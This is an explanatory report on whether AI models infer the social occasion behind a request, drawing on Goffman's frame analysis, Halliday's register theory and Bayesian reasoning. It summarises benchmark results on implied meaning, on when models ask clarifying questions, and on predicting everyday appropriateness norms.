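# How well language and image models recognise the social situation behind a request

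## What is a social frame, and what would count as inferring one?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer written requests with text. Vision-language models also accept pictures, and image generators produce or edit pictures from written requests. People use these systems for everyday tasks such as writing a toast or tidying up a class photograph. Such occasions carry expectations about what is fitting, which people rarely spell out. Research on context sensitivity examines whether the systems can infer the occasion from the little that a request contains, and whether their output suits it. Much of the vocabulary predates these systems and comes from sociology and linguistics.

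Suppose a model is asked to "write a few words about my uncle" and is given three facts: thirty-one years driving a bus, a loft full of pigeons and a habit of being late for everything. For a funeral, a good answer is short, uses the past tense and gives the mourners one or two things they will recognise. It can mention the lateness gently, as a habit everyone would now happily put up with. At a retirement dinner, the uncle is there to hear the speech, the buses matter more than the pigeons, and his colleagues have joked for decades about a bus driver who is always late. At a comic roast, a party where friends take turns insulting the guest of honour, the speech attacks the lateness first and turns kind only in the last line. The request and the facts are the same each time, but a speech written for the roast would be deeply hurtful at the funeral.

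A model has to infer the social situation when a user implies it, as in "the service is at eleven and my aunt wants it short", instead of stating it, as in "for the funeral on Friday". It infers the situation from cues, meaning anything in the request, a picture or their surroundings that is evidence of the kind of occasion. "Service" is such a cue, though it is weak evidence of a funeral if the user could plausibly mean a bus service.

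### Goffman's frames

A frame is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the shared understanding of what kind of situation is going on. His *Frame Analysis* (1974) starts from a question that people face whenever they enter a situation: "What is it that's going on here?" They seldom ask it aloud, but answer it through their behaviour, such as lowering their voices or reaching for a drink. Persson's *Framing Social Interaction* (2019) breaks the question into plainer ones about a person's own habits on such occasions, the expectations of the others present, and the proper way to behave. A frame therefore brings with it situational norms, which are shared expectations about how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation, so someone who recognises that they are at a funeral already has some idea of what is allowed.

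Goffman built on the work of the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who had watched monkeys play-fighting. A playful nip looks much like a bite, so the monkeys need some way to signal that they are playing. The same movement means different things in different frames, and the concept of a frame is useful only where this can happen.

Goffman called the most basic frames primary frameworks and divided them into natural and social. Natural frameworks cover events that nobody intends, such as a branch falling or a heart stopping. Social frameworks cover events that involve someone's will and the rules and habits that guide it.

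Keying turns an activity that already has a meaning into another version of itself, and the participants know it has been changed. Make-believe and contests are standard examples. A comic roast is a keying of insult. The lines are modelled on real abuse, but the guest of honour laughs because everyone present knows it is a roast. Role-play with a chatbot is also a keying, as is a test that everybody knows is a test. Keyings can be layered, which Goffman called lamination. When actors rehearse a film scene set at a roast, the insults are keyed three times, by the roast, the film and the rehearsal.

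In a fabrication, one party arranges things so that another forms a false belief about what is going on, as in a con or a practical joke. Davis and Gamson (1975), in *Review Symposium*, also list psychology experiments among the benign fabrications. From outside, a fabrication can look identical to a situation that everyone involved understands. If the uncle believes he is going to a quiet family lunch, the same roast speech, word for word, is part of a fabrication.

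Misframing means acting on a mistaken view of what kind of situation it is. Davis and Gamson's summary lists three ways keyed frames collapse: ambiguity, when someone cannot tell which frame applies; error, as when someone takes the filming of a bank robbery for a real robbery; and dispute, as when the police put a death down to a heart attack and a detective calls it murder. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, describes the remedy as "clearing the frame", in which each participant arrives at a workably correct view of what is going on and, usually, of how the others see it. The reply "Is this for a funeral or a party?" is an attempt to clear the frame, and it is probably the best reply available to the bare request about the uncle.

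People usually avoid misframing because the context shows which frame applies. In an example from Goffman that Persson quotes, a man who cleans off his dinner plate may be starved, polite, gluttonous or frugal, and the plate alone does not show which. Goffman defined context as the immediately available events that are compatible with one understanding of the frame and incompatible with others. This definition is useful for designing experiments. For example, the words "my uncle" fit both a funeral and a retirement dinner, but "He would have hated the fuss" almost certainly means a funeral.

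On Persson's reading, Goffman thought people mostly interpret what a situation already requires rather than define it as they please, because habits and institutions have settled it before they arrive. This makes it reasonable to mark a model right or wrong, since a funeral is still a funeral even if the model takes it for something else. Where participants themselves dispute the frame, there is no settled answer to mark against. The theory fits chatbots less well in another respect. Goffman's social situations consist of people who can see and hear one another, and who supply the missing evidence through their behaviour when the context falls short. A chatbot gets only typed text and perhaps a photograph, so it misses cues such as lowered voices.

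### The same word in linguistics and in news research

In research on language models, "frame" often means something other than a social frame. Sullivan (2023), in *Three levels of framing*, traces the confusion to about 1970, when a sociologist and the linguist Charles Fillmore, unaware of each other's work, each gave the word a technical meaning. Fillmore's semantic frame is the set of roles and props that a word calls to mind. "Buy", for example, calls to mind a buyer, a seller, goods and money. Computational linguists have long used FrameNet, a database of more than 1,200 such frames.

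In news research, framing an issue means selecting some aspects of it and making them more prominent to promote a particular view of the problem, its causes or its remedy. Otmakhova, Khanehzar and Frermann (2024), in *Media Framing*, give the example of refugees in a hotel. Writing that the authorities "imprisoned" rather than "detained" them brings in associations of crime and punishment, and with them a moral judgement. This usage descends from Goffman, but as Oxford University Press' *Who remembers Goffman?* (2018) points out, media scholars mostly treat frames as structures in the mind, whereas he treated them as social, and most have stopped citing him since about 1999.

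An obituary of the uncle involves all of these meanings of "frame". The word "uncle" implies a nephew or niece, which is a frame in Fillmore's sense. The writer's choice to call him stubborn or principled is framing in the newsroom sense. In Goffman's sense, the frame is that the text is an obituary, so readers don't expect a sales pitch or jokes about the will.

### Field, tenor and mode

Goffman's terms sort occasions into kinds. The linguist Michael Halliday described the situation from the side of language, and in a 1985 book with Ruqaiya Hasan split it into three variables. Field is what is happening, the social action in which people are engaged. Tenor is who is taking part, with their statuses, their roles and their relationship to one another. Mode is the part that language plays, including whether it is spoken or written and what the participants expect it to do for them. For the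 uncle they come out roughly like this:

| | Funeral | Retirement dinner | Comic roast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Mourning, remembering a life | Marking the end of a career | Mock insult as entertainment |
| Tenor | A relative addressing the bereaved | A relative addressing colleagues, with the uncle listening | A friend addressing friends, with the uncle as willing target |
| Mode | Text for reading aloud, without interruption | Text for reading aloud, ending in a toast | Text for performing, with pauses for laughter |

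Mode barely changes across the table, and most of the difference between the speeches comes from field and tenor. A sympathy card, by contrast, would keep roughly the same field as the funeral speech but change the mode, and the text would shrink to two sentences.

A register is a variety of language that goes with a kind of situation, such as conversation, news or academic prose. *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (Argamon, 2019) follows the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad in defining a register by its situation of use. The linguistic features by which people recognise it, which Biber found ways to count, are secondary. The paper also describes earlier text-generation systems, in which researchers set the values of field, tenor and mode by hand and the system had to find matching grammar and vocabulary. A chatbot asked only to "write a few words about my uncle" has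 to supply those values itself.

Pragmatic competence is the ability to understand and produce language as its context requires, beyond literal meaning. "A few words" is a conventional name for a short speech, so a model that returned five words would have taken the request too literally. The competence also includes knowing what to leave out. A eulogy can be well written in a suitable style and still be inappropriate because it mentions a divorce. Linguists who study speech events in their social setting use a checklist of contextual features called the SPEAKING grid, which *Revisiting discourse analysis in medical education research* describes. The letters stand for setting, participants, ends, act sequence, key, instrumentalities, norms and genre. Register is visible in the wording, but several of these items, especially ends and norms, affect whether a remark belongs in the speech at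 all.

### Three situations inside one request

A request can involve three situations: the one the text describes or the picture depicts, the one the user is in while asking, and the one where the output will end up. The discussion of the uncle's funeral has so far assumed only one.

Suppose a user uploads an old school portrait of their brother and asks an image generator to clean it up. The portrait was taken on school photo day and shows him with combed hair and a posed smile against a plain backdrop. He died three days ago, and the print will go on the front of the order of service at his funeral.

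Each of these situations governs a different part of a good answer. Photo day governs the content of the picture, so the boy should stay in his uniform and keep smiling. A model that swaps the blue backdrop for dark clouds has wrongly applied the funeral to that content. The evening at the kitchen table governs the text the system writes to accompany the picture, where "What a fun project!" would hurt. The funeral governs the finished object's crop, the space for a name and two dates, and the general lack of decoration.

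The same edit can be courteous or harmful depending on where the image will be used. Smoothing away a small scar may be harmless in a portrait for the family album. On a missing-child poster, a stranger may recognise the child by that scar, so the edit should leave the face unchanged. If the portrait is for a parody yearbook, a terrible haircut should stay because it is the point of the picture.

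A text request can likewise involve several different situations. The speech about the uncle may describe a riotous wedding in 1988, but the user may be too upset to write it and may need it for a reading in a chapel. The chapel should set the register of the speech, the user's state should set the tone of the chat around it, and the wedding should supply only content. Often the situations coincide, as when someone at a party wants a caption for a picture of the party. Such cases are easy to collect but make poor test items, since a fitting answer does not reveal which situation the model was responding to.

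### Recognition, norm knowledge and adjustment

A model needs three abilities to answer a request appropriately, and it can have some of them without the others. Recognition is identifying the frame from the cues. Norm knowledge is knowing what is appropriate once the frame is clear. Adjustment is producing text or pictures that fit the frame.

When a model fails to recognise the social situation, it misframes the request, in Goffman's sense, and often produces competent writing for the wrong occasion. For example, a user who needs a eulogy mentions their aunt and the service at eleven, and the model writes a lively retirement toast, even though it may know very well how to write both.

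Naming the frame does not help if the model gets the frame's norms wrong. Even when the user writes "funeral", the model might end with a plug for the family's bus company, or remove all humour because it assumes funerals allow none. The second mistake is more likely because it follows the stereotype. Many families laugh at funerals, and customs differ between communities, so the model also needs to know how far a norm applies and to whom.

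A model can fail to adjust its output correctly in two ways. Under-adjustment means ignoring a frame that matters. For example, a model may identify the funeral and advise against drinking stories when asked directly, then open its draft with one. Over-adjustment means changing the output for a frame that is absent or irrelevant. If a user asks for a spreadsheet formula and mentions the funeral only to explain a deadline, one line of sympathy is decent, but three paragraphs of it before the formula are a nuisance.

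A bad speech does not by itself show which of these went wrong. If the request states the frame, the model no longer has to recognise it. If the speech then comes out right, the model most likely failed to recognise the frame before, though it may have picked up the cues and given them too little weight. Asking the model what is fitting at a funeral tests only its knowledge of norms, and a good answer is little evidence about the rest.

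Asghari and Nenno (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, found this gap between defining and recognising a frame with a different kind of frame, the "strict father" and "nurturing parent" pictures of authority that underlie political argument. Models defined the frames well when asked. The researchers then had models rate how strongly various texts evoked each frame, and counted ratings of 80% or more as a detection. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, detected the nurturing parent in 90% of the texts that evoked it, but also in 62% of the control texts. The much larger Llama-3-70B detected it in all of the nurturing texts and 15% of the controls. Both models are long out of date, so these figures don't show what current systems can do. But the study still shows that neither a good definition nor a high detection rate without controls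 is evidence that a model recognises a frame.

A model can also appear to infer a frame when it is only using a safe default. A warm, faintly nostalgic tribute in response to every request about a relative will suit most funerals and a fair number of retirement dinners. To count as inferring the frame, the model must change its output when the cue changes. If two requests are identical except that one contains "he would have hated the fuss" and the other has "he will hate the fuss", the model should write a eulogy for the first and a toast for the second. Two such requests, which differ only in the detail that should change the answer, form a contrast pair. Irrelevant details should not have this effect. If replacing the relative's pigeons with tomatoes also turns the eulogy into a toast, the model was responding to something other than the frame.

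## Can models work out what a request leaves unsaid?

A reader who guesses from "He would have hated the fuss" that the occasion is a funeral is relying on the words "would have". Sociolinguists worked out much of how people make such inferences in conversation, and probability theory offers a compact way to write them down. It is harder to establish how well language models make them, because most of the available tests measure the related ability of understanding what a speaker meant by a remark.

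### Cues and activities

In *Socio-cultural knowledge in conversational inference*, the linguistic anthropologist John Gumperz (1982) used the term conversational inference for how people in a conversation judge each other's intentions and decide how to respond. They rely on grammar and vocabulary, but also on the setting, what they know, and their assumptions about each other's role and status. These assumptions can change during a conversation even when the setting doesn't, so Gumperz reasoned that there must be signals in the talk itself. He called these signals contextualisation cues. *Contextualization cues* (Center for Intercultural Dialogue, 2021) gives the example of a speaker who says "I love that idea", where only the delivery shows whether this is praise or sarcasm.

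Levinson (1997), in *Contextualizing ‘Contextualization Cues’*, compares a cue to a knot in a handkerchief, which reminds its owner that there is something to remember but leaves the owner to work out what. Some words imply a context by convention, as "even" does in "Even Harry will come", which implies that Harry was an unlikely guest. A cue is less fixed in meaning and prompts the listener to look for a frame in which the remark makes sense. It usually works together with several others, and it can suggest a different frame in the next sentence.

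According to Levinson, most cues lie in intonation, gesture and similar features, which typing removes. The cues that remain in text are mainly small grammatical words and the choice between words of different register. A user may write "passed" instead of "died", or "the service" instead of "the do". Levinson also argues that people can learn cues only through long immersion in a community, because the link between a cue and its meaning is loose and largely arbitrary. This is a problem for a model trained on a great deal of text from some communities and little from others.

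*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is a test of Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam with 578 items, all written by native speakers. In one example, a Tamil mother tells departing guests to wet their hands and go, which is a warm invitation to stay and eat. Of five models with published weights, three interpreted her words as telling the guests to go home and eat, and the other two as concern about hygiene.

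Cues point to activities, and activities limit what people can say. Levinson's *Activity types and language* (1979) introduced the activity type, a socially recognised kind of event with constraints on who takes part, where it happens and, above all, which contributions are allowed. His examples, quoted in Mazeland's *Activities as Discrete Organizational Domains* (2019), include teaching, a job interview, a football game and a dinner party. The concept is close to Goffman's frame but puts more weight on what participants may say. "What is the capital of France?" is a normal question in a lesson, where the teacher knows the answer and is checking whether the pupil does. At a dinner party, the same question is either a sincere request for information or rather rude.

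Someone who knows the activity can therefore interpret the remark. A remark is also evidence about which activity is going on if it would be normal in one activity and strange in another. A chatbot that has only a short request has to infer the activity from that request.

### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, puts the inference into one line:

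P(frame | request, context) ∝ P(request | frame, context) × P(frame | context)

The left side is the probability of a frame given the request and its context, such as earlier messages. On the right, the first term is the likelihood, the chance that someone in that frame would have written this request. The second is the prior, the probability of the frame before the request arrived. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each candidate frame's actual probability is the product of its two terms divided by the sum of these products across all candidate frames.

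Suppose a user writes, "Something short about Grandad for Saturday, please. Mum will read it out." For simplicity, assume the occasion is either a birthday or a funeral, and take some invented numbers. Of the people who ask for a few words about a grandfather, 80% are planning a birthday and 20% a funeral. The request would be worded this way by 10% of those planning a birthday and 20% of those planning a funeral, where it is more common for one relative to write and another to read. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for a birthday and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for a funeral, so a birthday is twice as likely.

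Then the user adds "Nothing gloomy." This makes a funeral more likely, even though the literal meaning suits a birthday party better, because people planning a birthday hardly need to rule out gloom. If 1% of the birthday planners and 20% of the funeral planners would add those words, the products become 0.0008 and 0.008, so the funeral is now ten times as likely as the birthday.

| Invented figures | Birthday | Funeral |
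|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of this wording | 10% | 20% |
| After the request | 67% | 33% |
| Chance of adding "Nothing gloomy" | 1% | 20% |
| After the addition | 9% | 91% |

Earlier messages change the prior. If the user had asked for florists near the crematorium ten minutes before, the probability of a funeral might already be 95%, and the model would need no further cue.

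A model can get this wrong in at least two ways. It can give too much weight to the prior and assume a birthday because birthdays are common. Or it can misjudge the likelihood, for example by treating "Nothing gloomy" as a sign of a cheerful occasion. Either mistake gives the user an unwanted birthday toast. The formula only describes what a good guess depends on, and a model doesn't have to calculate it explicitly.

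The likelihood term amounts to asking what this person would have written if the occasion were different. Some evidence suggests that practising such comparisons helps models. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, had models write their own practice problems about implied meaning, then trained them to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker would probably have said with a different intention. A control version used the same procedure with a general instruction to reason about the context. On a yes-or-no test of indirect answers, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B scored 82.7% before training, 84.3% after the control training and 86.5% after the training on alternatives. The 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of training is small, given a standard error of about 1.4 points on each score, but it went in the same direction on a second test.

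### Asking or assuming

A model that assigns a 67% probability to a birthday can write the toast or ask what the occasion is. The better choice depends on how much a mistake matters compared with the inconvenience of a question. Suppose a suitable draft earns 10 points, an unsuitable one loses 10, and asking loses 5 but guarantees a suitable draft. Asking then earns 5 points overall. Guessing with probability *p* of being right earns an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, which is more than 5 only if *p* is above 0.75. The model should therefore ask after the bare request, when the probability of a birthday is 67%, and write the toast after "Nothing gloomy", when it is 91%.

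In general, if a right answer earns *R* points, a wrong one loses *L* and asking a question loses *c*, guessing is better than asking when the probability *p* of guessing right is above 1 − *c*/(*R* + *L*). Ten points is probably too small a penalty for a birthday toast that reaches a grieving family. With a penalty of 50, the threshold rises to about 92%, so asking is again slightly better even at 91%. A chatbot can also write the likelier version and state its assumption in a line at the top, an option this calculation omits. A wrong guess then does much less harm.

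The figures of 10, 10 and 5 come from *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models make this choice well. In its game, the model builds structures from coloured blocks, following typed instructions that sometimes omit the colour or the number. If the speaker has just asked for three blue blocks and now wants "two blocks to the left", a listener would naturally assume they should be blue too. Linguists call such an inference cancelable because the speaker can withdraw it ("red ones, I mean") without contradicting anything they said.

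The model plays with two speakers, who each give 8 complete instructions and 12 that omit a detail. Pragmatic Pia omits a detail only when the natural assumption is correct, but for Literal Lisa that assumption is correct only 4 times out of 12. After each structure, the model finds out what the speaker wanted, so it can learn whose omissions are safe to fill in. Under these payoffs, a builder that always made the natural assumption would earn 120 points on Pia's incomplete instructions and lose 40 on Lisa's, while one that always asked would earn 60 with either, so the best policy is to make the assumption with Pia and ask Lisa for the missing detail.

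None of the three models learned to do this. In a separate run without questions, the models also rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. The first column of figures shows how much lower these ratings were for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's.

| Model | Drop in confidence with Lisa | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
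| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 lowered its confidence most with Lisa, the unreliable speaker, but almost never asked her anything. Gemini questioned both speakers about almost every gap, which was right for Lisa but wasted nearly 60 points with Pia. Claude asked often and treated the two speakers only slightly differently.

The models had little trouble inferring what an instruction left out. Without examples, they filled the gaps in Pia's instructions in the natural way between 89% and 98% of the time. They also noticed gaps, asking about almost every incomplete instruction in a pilot where questions carried no penalty. But they were weak at judging when a question was worth the penalty. People did better at this, even though nobody answered their questions. Half of them asked at least one, and those who did asked on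 37% of trials with Lisa and 28% with Pia.

If the models handled the request about Grandad the same way, GPT-5.1 would give every third user a birthday toast for a funeral, and Gemini would ask about the occasion even when the context made it almost certain. This is an extrapolation. Getting the colour of a block wrong matters much less than getting the occasion wrong, real conversations have no fixed penalty for asking a question, and newer models have replaced all three. But a model's stated confidence was clearly a poor guide to whether it would ask.

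### Tests of implied meaning

Most research on what people leave unsaid concerns implicature, which is what a speaker implies without stating. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume speakers are cooperating, so when a reply looks irrelevant, they search for a meaning that would make it relevant. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could tell if an indirect answer meant yes or no, using 600 exchanges such as "Did you leave fingerprints?" and "I wore gloves". People were right 86% of the time, GPT-4 about 82%, and models without instruction training about 60%. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) used multiple-choice questions to test seven phenomena, and the models of the time did worst on humour, irony and replies that flout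 a rule of conversation.

Models have since caught up on both tests. Park and colleagues' trained model reached its 86.5% on the exchanges from Ruis and colleagues. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) used five of the seven phenomena from the other test. Adding a short summary of Grice's theory to the prompt raised GPT-4o above the human score.

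*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) made the task harder by keeping the words the same and changing the scene. "Have you done your homework?" is a telling-off when a stern father says it to a daughter playing a video game. It means "I haven't done mine" when a panicked student asks her classmates, and it expresses regret when a teaching assistant asks it after realising that they set the wrong assignment. For each scene, the model chooses among five readings, and the wrong ones are what the same question would mean in other scenes. A model that ignored the scene and always chose the most common reading would therefore do badly.

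The researchers picked 30 everyday questions by hand, then had GPT-4o expand them to 300 and generate the scenes. They kept the 819 items on which at least four out of five people agreed. The main results are for the 400 hardest items. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the twelve models, at 67%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65%, GPT-5 62% and the small GPT-5-Nano 45%, while the human average was 88%.

That 21-point gap probably overstates how far models lag in ordinary conversation. Arai and Ren chose the hard items partly because people and the model disagreed about them, and requiring four out of five people to agree raised the human average. GPT-4o scored 82% on the full set, compared with 62% on the hard items.

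The errors are more informative than the totals. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one struggling with the groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People read this as an offer of help. The model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because of the word "confidently". In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, for the volume to be turned down. People took this literally, while the model read it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

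In terms of Bayes' rule, the model gave the evidence too much weight. A sheepish look is about as likely from someone making an awkward request as from someone apologising, so it should hardly change the answer. A chatbot with the same tendency might respond to a birthday request with a eulogy because of one sad-sounding word. Models can read too much into a cue as well as take a request too literally, though the second failing is better known.

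Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested whether good results on short, purpose-written items carry over to longer dialogue. Their test has 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. The dialogues come from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*. Ten native speakers of each language answered the same questions. All eight models did worse on the dialogues than on the purpose-written items. In English, their average score fell from 61% to 42% on humour, from 66% to 54% on irony and from 68% to 53% on replies that flout a conversational rule.

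Scores vary widely around the average because half of the models are small. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strongest model, outscored the native speakers on five of the six comparisons and came within about a point of them on the sixth.

| Television dialogue | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English humour | 78% | 66% |
| English irony | 95% | 85% |
| English flouted rules | 87% | 79% |
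| Chinese humour | 85% | 67% |
| Chinese irony | 95% | 90% |
| Chinese flouted rules | 90% | 91% |

Its largest lead in both languages is on humour, where the right answer is the original punchline from the script. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes but kept the wording of the dialogue, so a model that had met the script in training might recognise the punchline instead of inferring it. The researchers wrote the answers to the irony and flouted-rule items themselves, which makes those scores harder to explain by memory. Small differences mean little in any case, because each human figure is based on ten people and twenty items.

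When models misread the dialogues, they chose the literal meaning more often than people did when they made mistakes. The difference was greatest for Chinese irony, where literal readings made up 76% of the models' errors and 15% of the native speakers'. The models' scores also varied with language, in a way that fits Levinson's claim that people learn cues by immersion. The four models from Chinese developers averaged 67% in English and 71% in Chinese, while the four from Western developers averaged 66% in English and 56% in Chinese. Eight models are too few to separate the effect of the training data from other differences between the companies.

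### From the speaker's meaning to the occasion

Using any of these scores as evidence about frames is open to a serious objection. The items describe the situation, and the model has to interpret a remark made in it, whereas a chatbot often gets only the remark and has to infer the situation. In one DRInQ item, a timid guest asks "Don't you feel cold?" of a host who is sitting by an open, draughty window. The description supplies the setting, the relationship and the guest's temperament, so the model only has to conclude that the guest would like the window closed. By contrast, a user who wants something short about Grandad does not begin by explaining that they are a grieving grandchild.

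Some test questions can be answered without the story that describes the situation. Hu and colleagues removed the stories from their questions, leaving only the remark and the answer options. Accuracy fell sharply for irony, but much less for metaphors and indirect requests, in models and people alike. Someone who says "I am getting cold" is probably hinting at something wherever they are. When the researchers shuffled the words of the stories, the best models of 2022 still did reasonably well on most tasks, so they may have been responding to individual words rather than the whole scene.

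Answer options also help. Singh and colleagues tested the same phenomena in a second format, in which the model judges whether a proposed conclusion follows from a remark, contradicts it or does neither. Every model scored lower on this than on multiple choice, in every language. The formats differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the options. But the result is consistent with *Is the Pope Catholic?* (Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024), which found that older open models were on average better at picking out a speaker's meaning than at replying appropriately. Options help particularly with frames. A question with "funeral" and "birthday" as answers reveals that the occasion is in doubt, which the model has to notice for itself in a real request.

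The scores still have some value despite this objection. A model that could not connect "I wore gloves" with fingerprints would have little chance of connecting "Nothing gloomy" with a funeral. DRInQ also shows that the better models let the situation change their reading of the words, because its wrong answers are right in other scenes and a score of 67% is far above the 20% expected from blind guessing. When the strongest models misframe a request, general trouble with indirect language is becoming an unlikely explanation, at least in English and Chinese.

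But this evidence covers only half of the inference. Researchers could test the other half by reversing the same materials. They would give the model "Have you done your homework?" and what the speaker meant, then ask it to work out who is talking and where. A harder version would leave out the meaning and give the model only what a user would really type, with no list of occasions to choose from.

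Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. One Malayalam item is set at a wedding, where a young relative accepts a gift of cash and says that it wasn't necessary. The models took this for a real refusal. The item mentions the wedding, so they can't have failed to recognise it. They seem to have lacked the knowledge that at such a wedding it is polite to protest while taking the money.

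## Do language models know what is appropriate in a given situation?

The models seem to have lacked norm knowledge in the case of the Malayalam wedding guest. Of the three abilities, this is the easiest to test on its own, because a researcher can name the situation and ask what is appropriate in it. Psychologists developed a method for doing this half a century before anyone applied it to chatbots.

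Price and Bouffard (1974), in *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, asked 52 undergraduates how appropriate each of 15 behaviours would be in each of 15 situations. The behaviours, which include talking, kissing, belching and sleeping, came from diaries that students had kept for a day. The situations include a church, a job interview and a football game. Crossing the two lists makes it possible to split each average rating into parts:

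rating = overall average + effect of the behaviour + effect of the situation + interaction

The effect of the behaviour, which Price and Bouffard called behavioural appropriateness, is why fighting is less acceptable than eating almost everywhere. The effect of the situation, which they called situational constraint, reflects how far an occasion restricts what people may do. The interaction is what these two effects don't explain, as when a behaviour that is usually frowned on is fine in one place. All three substantially affected the students' ratings.

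The interaction between behaviour and situation matters most for context sensitivity. Without it, a model could still learn that fighting is rude and drinking water is harmless, or that people may do less in church than in their own room, but not that a behaviour suits one occasion in particular. A companion paper, *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations* (1974), used ratings of this kind to sort situations and behaviours into four clusters each, and found that some behaviour clusters were appropriate only in certain situation clusters. This is close to Goffman's idea that occasions come in kinds, each with its own rules.

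*Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023) repeated the exercise with 37 behaviours and the original 15 situations. Each of 555 Americans rated ten behaviours in five situations, from 0 for extremely inappropriate to 9 for extremely appropriate. Averaged over all situations, fighting was rated lowest, at 0.71, and drinking water highest, at 7.70. Four qualities explained 62% of the differences between these averages: how loud, aggressive, space-consuming and pleasurable a behaviour is. A model could therefore get many of the averages roughly right just by knowing what annoys bystanders.

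### Predicting American ratings

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used these ratings to test four models. They asked each model to imagine that people from the United States had rated a behaviour such as crying on a bus, and to estimate the average rating to two decimal places. They asked about each of the 555 combinations five times and averaged the answers.

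The researchers scored each model's estimates by R², the share of the variation in the human averages that the estimates explain, and by mean absolute error, the average distance between an estimate and the human average, in points on the scale. They also calculated this error for each of the 555 people, treating the person's own ratings as estimates of the average, and counted how many people had a larger error than each model. People could give only whole numbers, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the models' estimates rounded.

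| Model | R² | Error | People outperformed | Error, rounded | People outperformed, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 100% | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82–0.91 | 0.76 | 99.5% | 0.85 | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 0.95 | 96.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the unrounded result for GPT-4.5 but rounded results for the other three models, which makes GPT-4.5's lead look slightly larger than it is. GPT-5 has the highest R² but a larger error than GPT-4.5, which is possible because rating everything one point too high adds a full point to a model's error without lowering its R². GPT-5 was therefore better at telling which behaviours people find more appropriate, although GPT-4.5's ratings were closer to people's.

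All four models clearly predict American norms well. It is less clear how well they account for the situation, because a single R² for all 555 combinations mixes the three effects that Price and Bouffard separated. The 37 behaviours' averages would explain part of the variation by themselves. The largest errors are a better guide to how well the models judge particular situations.

### Errors in church and at the cinema

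Strimling and colleagues listed the ten combinations where GPT-4.5's estimates were furthest from the human average, then checked the other models' errors on them. Four of the ten appear here, with each model's estimate on the 0 to 9 scale.

| | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
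| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |

Three models rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did. (The paper's text gives the average human rating as 6.53, but its table gives 6.43, and only the latter matches the models' reported errors.) Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models interpreted the question as being about someone absorbed in a book during the service, while people thought of reading hymns, prayers and scripture. GPT-5 made the opposite error, rating reading in church as more appropriate than people did.

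All four models err in the same direction about the cinema. The researchers guess that the models misjudge mumbling because it sounds like a bad habit, although in a dark cinema it is the most considerate way to speak to a neighbour. They suggest that the models misjudge kissing because films and novels often show couples kissing at the movies but rarely mention the person in the row behind. Nobody looked inside the models to test these explanations.

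Another possible explanation is that the models exaggerated how much being in a cinema matters, the same mistake as taking a sheepish look for an apology. People's average ratings across all situations were 4.43 for kissing and 4.58 for mumbling, close to the ratings they gave each behaviour in a cinema. The explanation holds if the models rate both behaviours about right in other situations.

The correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Some of this comes from chance variation in the human averages, which adds the same error to every model's results. But the typical standard error of those averages was only 0.32 points, so the models must also share some real misconceptions. A second model used to check the first one's judgement will therefore often make the same mistake.

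### What beating the average person means

One objection to the claim that models outperform nearly everyone is that the model was asked to predict the average rating, while each person gave their own opinion. If half of a group rates kissing at the movies 2 and the other half rates it 7, the average is 4.5 and every person misses it by 2.5 points. A model that answers 4.5 is exactly right, though it may know no more about what is appropriate at the movies than anyone in the group. Even if its answer were rounded to 4 or 5, it would miss by only 0.5 points.

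Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are mostly reporting what they believe the shared norm is, so people and models are estimating the same thing. This is convincing for fighting in church, where personal taste matters little, but less so where people disagree, which is also where predicting the average helps most. The researchers acknowledge that a fairer comparison would ask people to predict the average too.

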